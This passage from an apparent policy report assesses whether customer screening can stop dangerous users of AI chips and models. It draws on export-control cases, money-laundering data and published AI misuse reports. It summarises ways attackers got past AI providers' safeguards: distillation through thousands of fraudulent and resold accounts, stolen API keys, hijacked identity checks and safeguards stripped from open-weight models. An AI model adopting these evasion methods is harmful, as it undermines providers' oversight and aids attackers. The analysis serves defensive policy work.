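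How much an ownership rule raises the catch rate depends on what share of dangerous attempts come from such companies. Suppose a tenth of dangerous customers are listed companies applying in their own names, as in the original example, and another tenth are their unlisted, majority-owned subsidiaries. An ownership rule would then double coverage from 0.1 to 0.2. If the provider identified the subsidiaries' owners 60% of the time, the catch rate would also double, from 3.9% to 7.8%. If it identified them only 30% of the time, the catch rate would be 5.8%. The rule would add nothing for a lone attacker and little for a criminal group that doesn't use companies.

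### Who keeps a record of the owners

Thirty per cent may be optimistic for a provider that relies on public records. Crowell, a law firm, notes that many affiliates operate in places where ownership information is hard to get or doesn't exist. Governments spent years building registers of beneficial owners to fix this, but some have since retreated.

A US law that took effect in January 2024 required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there. This was a serious loss for investigators but made less difference to AI companies, which never had access to the reports. The reports were not public, although banks could consult them with a customer's consent.

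European registers used to be more open. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to them, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers within days. A later EU law restores access for people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists investigating money laundering. A company checking a prospective customer may qualify, but applying for access is impractical when sign-up takes two minutes.

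Britain's register is public and free, but for years nobody checked what companies put in it. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 registered owners listed as under two years old, and five people listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. Since November 2025 Britain has been phasing in identity checks for owners and directors. These checks should remove the entries for infants, but they are less useful against nominees, whose passports are genuine.

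Even an accurate register may not show whether a company falls under a 50 percent rule. The British register records people who hold more than 25% of a company, so several listed parties with smaller stakes could together own most of a company without appearing as owners. The proposed cloud rule has the same gap. A careful reader of the British records might still find these parties in the company's separate list of shareholders. Registers of beneficial owners are also meant to identify the individual at the top of the ownership chain, while most of the owners that matter for the Entity List are companies in the middle. A state-owned defence group has no individual owner, so many registers would record a senior manager instead.

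Ordinary corporate filings sometimes reveal a listed owner. Sayari describes Latamfiberhome, a cable company in Ecuador whose English website gives no hint of a foreign owner. Ecuadorian records show that Fiberhome, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owns 51% of it. Sayari presents this as a case with no outward sign of the owner, but the subsidiary's name contains the parent's. A person might well notice this, though software that compares whole names might miss it because of the added "Latam".

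### What Cadence's staff knew

Sometimes the seller has information that a register lacks. Cadence, a California company that makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to breaking export controls and to pay about $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias for the National University of Defense Technology. This Chinese military university had been on the Entity List since February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers thought to simulate nuclear explosions.

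Software comparing the customer's name with the university's would not have found a match. But according to the US Justice Department, employees in China knew or had reason to know who the customer was. A few months after the listing, a sales manager told colleagues to use the alias when writing in English and the university's name only when writing in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive.

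American export law holds a seller responsible for what it has reason to know as well as for what is on the list. This standard is stronger than name-matching and covers aliases and fronts that no ownership rule would catch. But it depends on an employee learning who the customer really is and reporting it, and at Cadence the employees who knew stood to lose sales if they did. A compute provider negotiating a large contract is in a similar position, because its sales team will meet the customer and may work out who is behind it. When a small customer opens an account through a web form, there is usually no employee who would find out.

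### Listed companies and rented chips

For several years, a listed Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them without needing a front company. ForkLog's *Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing* relays a Financial Times report about iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019. Employees said iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips and trained its models on other companies' machines. Renting was expensive but workable. SenseTime, another listed company, bought equipment through subsidiaries that were not on the list.

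A provider screening names could have recognised iFlytek at once, but it would not necessarily have refused the company, because export controls generally did not cover rented chips. An ownership rule is meant to stop purchases like SenseTime's.

A harder case is that of Aivres, a California server maker affiliated with Inspur. Asia Times, summarising investigations by the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, reports that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in just under two years from April 2024, including over $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ended up using those computers. Nvidia said it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners.

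Aivres supplied the machines but did not rent out the computing power itself. The Affiliates Rule would have missed Aivres for two reasons. Inspur reportedly held only 33% of the company, and the rule covers only companies outside the United States, as Debevoise's *Commerce Department Expands Export-Controls Rules to Foreign Affiliates* (2025) points out.

Governments can also list a company long after they first suspect it. According to *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026), the US government began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024. Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List only in November 2026, on the ground that it might divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. For 17 months, a seller could have identified Megaspeed as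 a risk from Nvidia's list but not from the Entity List. This supports letting sellers share the names of customers they refuse, though such lists can include companies against which nobody has proved anything.

Listed buyers inside China may not need an affiliate abroad. The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan has been on the Entity List since 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a procurement notice from June 2026 in which the centre, under its own name, awarded a Chinese supplier a contract for Nvidia graphics cards and small AI computers. The contract was worth only about $22,000, and one of the products may have been a version made for the Chinese market. Still, screening by American companies could not have stopped the final sale, because the seller was Chinese.

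By the summer of 2026 the US government was paying more attention to rented chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to identify which Chinese AI firms were legally renting chips overseas. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

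The new rule uses the location of companies' headquarters rather than a list of names. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that was already serving such companies has 90 days to get a licence.

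This rule should raise coverage of large Chinese customers far more than the Affiliates Rule would. It applies to a new subsidiary immediately, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. But it also covers thousands of Chinese companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

It does not cover smaller customers. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export law, added up across a data centre and any others linked to it. This is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The data centre still has to find out where the customer's ultimate parent is, so all the problems with ownership records apply here too. A company that hides its parent well enough to evade the Affiliates Rule may also evade this one.

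### Harmless subsidiaries and the cost of looking

Ownership rules also catch harmless companies. SMIC, a maker of advanced chips, owns two private schools, in Beijing and Shanghai. It founded them for its employees' children, and they now take other pupils too. The Beijing school says it has 300 teachers. Because SMIC owns both schools outright, the Affiliates Rule would put them under the same restrictions as SMIC.

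Matthew Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, has argued both for and against a rule covering the subsidiaries of listed companies. He told a Kharon event that the lack of one was frustrating because a listed company could so easily set up another subsidiary. The Wire China reported that he said at an event in May 2025 that the real argument against such a rule is that goods may be dangerous in one division of a company and harmless in another.

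The schools are a different sort of false positive from people who share a listed person's name, whom a date of birth can often clear. The match is correct because SMIC owns the schools, so no further fact will clear them and someone has to decide that they are harmless.

The bureau lets affiliates ask for an exclusion, and it expected about 30 such requests a year under the Entity List. This safeguard is reasonable in principle, but changing an entry takes a unanimous vote of a committee drawn from several departments, so a school that needed new software by September might not get an exclusion in time.

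The other complaint is about the work left to companies. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the department under President Biden, told The Wire China that the government was shifting the burden of deciding to companies that are not ready for it. The bureau accepts that tracing owners takes longer than searching a list, but replies that exporters should already be doing it to comply with the Treasury's rule and can buy the data from specialist firms.

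That reply is fair to large exporters but less fair to a small one that now has to trace a Chinese group with a hundred subsidiaries. The penalties apply even to honest mistakes, so companies with cautious lawyers may refuse any customer whose owners they can't identify, including many legitimate customers.

How practical it is for an AI company to trace a customer's owners depends on how much the customer spends. If a customer wants to rent several hundred advanced chips, spending a few days on this costs little compared with the contract, and the provider would probably want to know who is paying anyway. Tracing would make no sense for a customer who spends $20 a month on API requests. The provider could instead ask who owns the company and record the answer. This would catch careless customers and give investigators something to check, but a customer with a reason to hide a listed owner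 would presumably lie.

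## What money-laundering controls have intercepted

Banks have been identifying customers, tracing owners and watching payments for decades, so their results can be examined. The modern international system dates from 1989, when the G7 group of rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards nearly every country has agreed to follow. Critics usually judge the system by the share of criminal money that authorities seize, which most estimates put between about 0.1% and 2%. These estimates are very rough, and they don't measure how well banks recognise dangerous customers.

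### Estimates of the share seized

Each estimate divides the money authorities took from criminals by the money criminals made. Governments keep poor records of how much they took, and nobody has records of how much criminals made.

In *Estimating illicit financial flows*, a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) pooled the results of earlier studies. They estimated that the proceeds of all crime in 2009 were $2.1 trillion, or 3.6% of world output, and that $1.6 trillion of this was available for laundering through the financial system. They thought the authorities probably seized or froze around 0.2% of the money laundered that way, which implies about $3 billion.

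Pietschmann and Walker's range for criminal proceeds, $1.4–3.2 trillion, mostly reflects how much earlier studies disagreed. If those studies shared a mistake, the true figure could lie outside the range. The estimates also depend on what counts as crime. Their estimate of laundered money, 2.7% of world output, would fall to about 1% if they counted only transnational crime, such as drug trafficking, and would rise if they added tax and customs offences.

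*Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) describes a survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, of the national offices that recover criminal assets, covering 2010 to 2014. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for frozen assets, but only 15 for assets that courts had finally confiscated. Assuming the same shares of GDP across the whole EU, Europol estimated that €2.4 billion was frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated each year. It put these sums at 2.2% and 1.1% of the €110 billion that a research institute estimated illegal markets in the EU earn.

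Europol left the highest and lowest figures out of each year's average. In 2010 the highest came from an office that reported €9.1 billion in frozen assets, nearly four times Europol's estimate for the entire EU. The highest figure was at least €4.4 billion every year. Some offices reported the total they were holding rather than what they had frozen that year, which may explain the high figures. But if those figures were amounts frozen in a single year, the EU was freezing at least 4% of criminal earnings.

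A higher estimate of criminal earnings would instead lower the share frozen. If criminals in the EU earned 3.6% of GDP, as Pietschmann and Walker estimated for the world, rather than the 0.9% that Europol used, the share would be about 0.5%.

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the most pessimistic of the well-known estimates, concluding that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind this, about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion a year. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings can't be definitive. Pietschmann and Walker's figures imply that almost the same amount was intercepted in 2009, so the two estimates may not be independent.

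Newer figures are no more precise. Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role* cites FATF figures showing that authorities intercept 1–2% of a $4 trillion illicit economy. That would be $40–80 billion a year, at least 13 times Pol's figure. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that in January 2026 EU justice ministers discussed a confiscation rate of less than 2%.

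| Estimate | Intercepted per year | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker | About $3 billion (implied) | $1.6 trillion available for laundering worldwide | 0.2% |
| Europol, frozen | €2.4 billion | €110 billion earned in illegal EU markets | 2.2% |
| Europol, confiscated | €1.2 billion | €110 billion earned in illegal EU markets | 1.1% |
| Pol | $3 billion | $3 trillion in criminal funds worldwide | 0.1% |
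| FATF, as reported by Compliance Week | $40–80 billion (implied) | $4 trillion illicit economy | 1–2% |

The highest of these shares is about 20 times the lowest. But even if the true figure were twice Europol's, criminals would keep more than 95% of what they make.

### Why the seizure rate is not a catch rate

The share of criminal customers whom banks recognise could be much higher than the seizure rate, or lower. A bank that recognises a drug trafficker and refuses to open an account adds nothing to the seizure figures. If it opens the account and reports the trafficker, the money counts only if the police act on the report and freeze it. Cash that the police find in a warehouse counts even if no bank was involved.

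A lot of criminal money also never enters a bank. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) review the evidence on the whole system and argue that most drug money may not need laundering, because dealers receive cash and spend it on more drugs and everyday expenses. Pietschmann and Walker's model of the cocaine trade likewise implies that 92% of wholesalers' gross profits were available for laundering, but only 46% of retailers'.

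Bank checks can do little about a dealer who pays suppliers in cash, but most of these estimates include that dealer's income in the total. The catch-rate formula accounts for such cases with the factor *s*, the share of dangerous attempts that go through a provider that screens.

### Suspicious reports and false alerts

Banks that suspect laundering have to report it to a government financial intelligence unit. American firms file millions of these reports a year, but the number is a poor measure of how well the system works because banks file many of them defensively, to avoid trouble with regulators. Sharman mentions complaints about "junk reporting" that floods the authorities with low-quality reports.

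A rise in suspicious activity reports can even be a bad sign. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites research suggesting that banks with falling profits relax their checks, take on more criminal clients and then file more reports. Data on how often investigators open a report and what they do next would be more useful than the number filed.

Some reports clearly help investigations. In the United States, they often support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence, according to Nazzari and Reuter's review, as summarised in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). An earlier review, Levi and Reuter's *Money Laundering* (2006), also concluded that the system helps investigations. But both findings could be true even if only a small share of the millions of reports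 were useful, so they don't show how many were needed.

Before a bank reports anything, its staff have to sort through the alerts from its software. In list-based screening, nearly all of these alerts can be false. Many British firms had found no true match among their clients since 2022, so every client alert at those firms in that period was either false or wrongly dismissed by staff.

The share of suspicious-payment alerts that are false is harder to measure. A bank can count how many alerts its staff dismiss, but some of those may have been real, and it often never learns whether the customers it reported had done anything wrong. A "false-alert rate" based on staff decisions therefore measures how often staff disagree with the software. That helps with planning workloads but doesn't show how many criminals the software or the staff missed.

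### The dispute over effectiveness

Nazzari and Reuter find no evidence that money laundering is declining, or that it has become harder or more expensive. They blame weak supervision, governments that promoted the rules but failed to apply important parts of them, and banks that repeatedly broke the rules. Nearly every large American and Western European bank has paid fines for money-laundering violations, and many of the cases involved the board of directors.

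Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that there was "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. Lewis complained that checks often become a box-ticking exercise.

At the speakers' session, FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, disagreed with Nazzari and Reuter's verdict. He said the system was a work in progress and that the next round of country evaluations would put more weight on results. Others objected that nobody knows what the world would be like without the controls. Fracassi and colleagues make the related point that seizure figures leave out criminals who give up and those who have to use slower or more expensive methods.

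This objection is correct, and it is a good reason not to read a 1% seizure rate as a 99% failure rate. But the data gaps that Levi, Reuter and Halliday found also make it hard to show that the controls work. Haberly, Shipley and Barrington (2023), in *Corruption, shell companies and financial secrecy*, similarly describe "fundamental uncertainty" about whether the reforms have reduced flows of corrupt money.

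The price of laundering might help show whether the controls work, because criminals should have to pay more if laundering becomes harder. The cost of smuggling drug cash from the Netherlands to Colombia shows that some criminals pay a lot to move dirty money, but it doesn't show that the price has risen.

The two sides also don't always have the same goal in mind. Ferwerda (2018) asked officials and prosecutors around the EU what the policy was for and got a range of answers besides reducing money laundering. The American evidence is fairly encouraging if the purpose is to help the police build cases, but there is much less evidence of success if it is to keep criminals out of banks or reduce crime. A government that requires AI companies to screen customers would have the same problem unless it first decided whether it wanted to stop misuse, deter it or trace it afterwards.

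### What happened when countries tightened their rules

Fracassi and colleagues provide the best causal evidence. FATF assesses each country roughly once a decade, and countries make more than 85% of their improvement in the three years after their assessment. FATF decides the order at the start of each round, and that order has little to do with how much crime a country has in a given year. The researchers could therefore compare each assessed country with five similar ones that FATF wasn't assessing at the time.

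Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% in the assessed countries. The study found no measurable effect on drug prices, overdoses, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the following four years.

The 31% increase is a real achievement, but it probably started from a low base. If the authorities had been detecting 2% of laundering schemes, they would now detect 2.6%. Some of it may also have come from governments enforcing existing laws more vigorously because FATF was watching, rather than from better checks by banks.

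The lack of any effect on other crimes is weaker evidence than it looks. Crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short for criminals to change their behaviour. Better detection can also raise recorded crime while deterrence lowers actual crime. The study also tests only a modest tightening of the rules. Countries' average scores rose by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 4, so the results can't show what would happen if a country had no controls.

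Stricter rules may also move crime instead of preventing it. Fracassi and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which tougher enforcement reduced the deposits that criminal entities kept in banks. The checks clearly had an effect, but the criminals may have put the money somewhere else.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The seizure rates should not go into the catch-rate formula because they measure money rather than customers and depend heavily on what the police do. The banking record can still give some idea of how AI screening would perform, though it is a better guide to some kinds of misuse than others.

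One big difference is that a drug organisation has new money to launder every week, which gives banks many chances to notice. Suppose monitoring had a 1% chance of spotting each transfer, independently of the others. Over 100 transfers, it would have a 63% chance of spotting at least one. If each conversation with an AI model carried the same 1% risk of detection, someone who needed three conversations would have a 97% chance of going unnoticed.

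Distillation is more like money laundering than seeking help with a pathogen is, because it takes many requests. The banking record is too optimistic a guide to how well screening would stop someone seeking help with a pathogen, because a single success could be enough.

Criminals also want to eventually spend the money they launder, which creates a connection between the account and the person. Investigators may find this connection years later, and a court can still order confiscation. An attacker who gets working code from a model can abandon the account the same day, and a court cannot take the code back.

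AI companies have one large advantage over banks because they can read what customers ask for. A bank may be unable to tell whether $9,000 came from selling a car or selling heroin, but an AI developer can easily tell a request for software to shut down a hospital's computers from a request for help with homework. The developer can also refuse a single request without deciding whether the customer is a criminal. In this respect, the banking record probably understates what AI companies can catch.

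The advantage is smaller where honest and dangerous customers ask for the same thing, as security testers and hackers often do. It mostly disappears for a provider that rents out chips without seeing what customers run on them. Such a provider knows who pays, how much and when, which is roughly what a bank knows.

The financial incentives also differ. Banks can make a lot of money from launderers, which may be one reason so many have broken the rules, and Global Anticorruption Blog reports that repeated fines don't seem to hurt their share prices. An AI company earns almost nothing from an attacker on a $20 subscription, so it has little financial reason to ignore the misuse. It has more reason to when a customer is renting thousands of chips, and in those cases it may behave as the banks have.

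Banks also had advantages that most AI companies lack. For decades they have been legally required to identify their customers, and supervisors inspect them and can fine them. Large banks still failed repeatedly. An AI company that checks only a small share of its users, under rules it wrote itself, should not expect its identity checks to work better than those of banks.

Penalties could make AI companies check customers more carefully, but banks have not always responded to penalties as regulators wanted. Regulators told banks to drop only the customers who were too risky, and fined banks that kept such customers. According to Sharman, many banks responded by dropping whole classes of customers, such as firms that send money abroad for migrants. An AI company facing similar fines might find it easier to refuse everyone from certain countries than to work out which of them were dangerous.

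## Recorded misuse of AI services and how it was detected

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of customers they have caught misusing their models. These cases are more direct evidence about AI screening than the banks' record, though they are far from a fair sample. In the nine cases below, where anyone has explained how users were caught, investigators found them through their behaviour, an outside tip or their own carelessness. No one has attributed any of the nine detections to a match with a list.

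### Nine cases

Seven of the nine cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The first case comes from an earlier Anthropic announcement, and the last from the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it checked any of these users against a list, so the second column is partly a judgement based on what it reveals about them. It also rarely says how long a user was active before the ban, so the last column gives what the published details imply. A "stolen key" is a stolen API key, the secret code a customer's software uses to identify itself to the AI company.

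| User | On a list at the time? | What exposed them | How long they were active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese AI laboratories accused of copying Claude | A country rule barred them | Traffic patterns, shared payments and request metadata | Long enough for 16 million exchanges |
| Russian-speaking spies linked to the group Midnight Blizzard | Perhaps the agency behind them, probably not the operators | Not published | At least several days |
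| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them students | Unlikely | Not published | At least a month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Unknown | Not published | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| A French-speaking political hacker | Unlikely | Not published | A month, on stolen keys |
| Russian-speaking extortionists who attacked AI companies | Unknown | Not published | At least four days |
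| A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | The Wagner Group was, but perhaps not this person | A tip from people who investigate Wagner | Not published |
| A French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Unlikely | Shared web hosting that tied the sites to one account | Probably months |
| The suspected attacker of South Korean banks | Unlikely, though Anthropic's country rule applied | Files left open on the internet | About two weeks |

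In most of these cases, there was little that a list could have matched. Two of the Chinese-speaking hackers were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies. The French-speaking hacker, who Anthropic thinks worked alone, got into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement.

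Anthropic argues that the skill behind an attack no longer shows who is responsible, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a team. Few teams could run such campaigns before, and governments already knew many of them. If unknown students can now do similar damage, coverage (the share of dangerous customers who are on a list) falls even when governments keep adding names.

Of these users, the propagandist is the one list-based screening would be most likely to catch. Anthropic linked this user to the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation under American sanctions. But the user presented the work as that of a local radio station, and Anthropic began its review only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the group. A list could help only after someone had connected the user to Wagner. The model blocked the worst request,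 which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its threat reports describe a tiny fraction of its bans. Anthropic says that the published cases aren't typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Most of the 1.45 million accounts were probably much less harmful, since the company also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude in an unsupported country.

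A case becomes public only if someone notices it, works out roughly who was responsible and decides to publish. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of cases through its detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. A user missed by all of these doesn't appear in any report. The durations in the table are therefore probably too short, because the users who have avoided detection longest may not have been found yet.

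The selection also hides the effect of entry checks, because customers refused at sign-up never appear in threat reports. The table can show what kinds of people get past the checks and what catches them later, but it can't be used to calculate a catch rate or to conclude that the checks stop nobody.

Monitoring also looks more effective than it is, because companies write mostly about the misuse their own systems found. Misuse those systems missed becomes public only when an outsider finds it, as CrowdStrike did in South Korea.

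### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after | What linked the accounts to it |
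|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

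Anthropic's country rule already barred all three laboratories, and they are so well known that a reviewer who saw their names would have recognized them without fuzzy matching. They got in because the accounts were in other names. In the catch-rate formula, the country rule made *c* equal to 1 for these customers, but *i*, the share whose true identity the provider establishes, was zero for the accounts that got through. Anthropic doesn't say how many other attempts it refused, so *i* could have been higher across all the laboratories' attempts.

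Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A single account might therefore have looked ordinary. A single request might have looked ordinary too. One typical prompt was an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. The pattern became obvious only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

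DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Some of their prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which is useful for training a model to reason. Moonshot was harder to spot because it used hundreds of accounts of different types.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic gives no start dates, so readers cannot tell how long any of the campaigns lasted.

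Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this. It did not publish the account data, though it says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases. It also had an interest in the accusation, which it used to argue for keeping export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits and that many people online were unsympathetic, pointing to Anthropic's own record of collecting training data. In 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded pirated copies of their books.

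In a partial reply, a Moonshot official said that the gains in a later model, Kimi K3, came from original architecture and not from copying other models, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Moonshot's models. This doesn't answer the February accusation, because a laboratory can design a new architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model. 佘 makes the better point that Moonshot released a stronger model in October 2026, after American companies had tightened their defences. That suggests Moonshot can improve without copying, unless the defences still let some copying through.

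The basic accusation seems plausible, even if the exact numbers can't be checked. OpenAI has made similar claims about Chinese laboratories, and Avis notes that both companies detected the copying mainly by watching accounts for suspicious patterns.

Anthropic responded partly by strengthening identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also began giving other AI developers and cloud providers technical signs of copying.

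### Resold and stolen access

The three laboratories reached Claude largely through proxy resellers. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another.

A reseller defeats list-based screening even if the AI company checks every account holder, because the people who write the requests never deal with the company. To refuse those people by name, the company would need the reseller to identify them, and a reseller whose business depends on fraudulent accounts won't do that.

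Some attackers skip the sign-up by stealing a real customer's API key. The French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' traffic. The extortionists in the table broke into an AI vendor's test system, stole its keys for several providers' models and used those instead of their own. They then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the thieves took all these keys from customers and never got into its own systems.

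Stolen keys are the worst case for any check on who the customer is. The account belongs to a genuine business that may have passed every test, so a careful identity check makes the thief look more legitimate. Repeating the check won't help, because the owner would pass again. The AI provider has to notice that the account is being used differently, or wait for the owner to notice the charges.

Brokers now buy stolen keys for AI services from thieves and supply them to resellers, who replace each key as it runs out. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole those customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

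Criminals also attack identity checks directly. The extortionists ran lookalike websites where victims completed a genuine identity check for another service, and then took over the verified session. An earlier threat report, Anthropic (2025), includes a case of AI-powered services that produce synthetic identities. Companies that introduce stricter checks will probably face a trade in accounts that have already passed them.

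### The South Korean bank intrusions

The attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 are useful because investigators outside the AI companies reconstructed them. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that the attacks had targeted at least nine banks since late September. Among the victims, Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000.

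CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified the servers behind the campaign. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address. An open folder on the server there contained Chinese-language instructions for an AI model, and those instructions mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong. Open folders on the Hong Kong server contained the attacker's AI chat histories. In one chat, the user asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied an age, a university and a home town in Guangdong.

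CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, but nobody has confirmed the person's identity. A man who answered a phone number listed in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The attacker used ARTEX, a free hacking tool made for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX has to connect to an external AI model. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model, but also used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code.

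Claude Code is Anthropic's program for running coding agents, but these sessions evidently used other companies' models. The attacker also asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data, according to CrowdStrike. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says it is unclear which model powered the rest of the Claude sessions. So the attacker may have got less help from Anthropic's models than the headlines suggested, and the case is weaker evidence that Anthropic's country rule failed than it first appears.

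This case is better evidence about *s*, the share of dangerous attempts that go through a provider that screens. The attacker would still have had the DeepSeek model used for most of the work even if Anthropic had kept them out completely. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached that model through a proxy reseller too.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published three weeks later, describes a second campaign that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

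### Models that anyone can download

Attackers can avoid providers by using open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run without opening an account or proving their identity. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that its developer can't recall it. List-based screening and provider monitoring therefore don't cover downloaded models, and with some work users can also stop the models from refusing requests.

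How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored as high as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

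The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have shrunk since. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In AISI's later tests on three sets of simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a Claude model from June 2026, which would mean a gap of about five months when Kimi's weights came out in November.

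Older AI capabilities can still do damage. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker can do this without the best model available, as long as the attack is ready before users receive the update.

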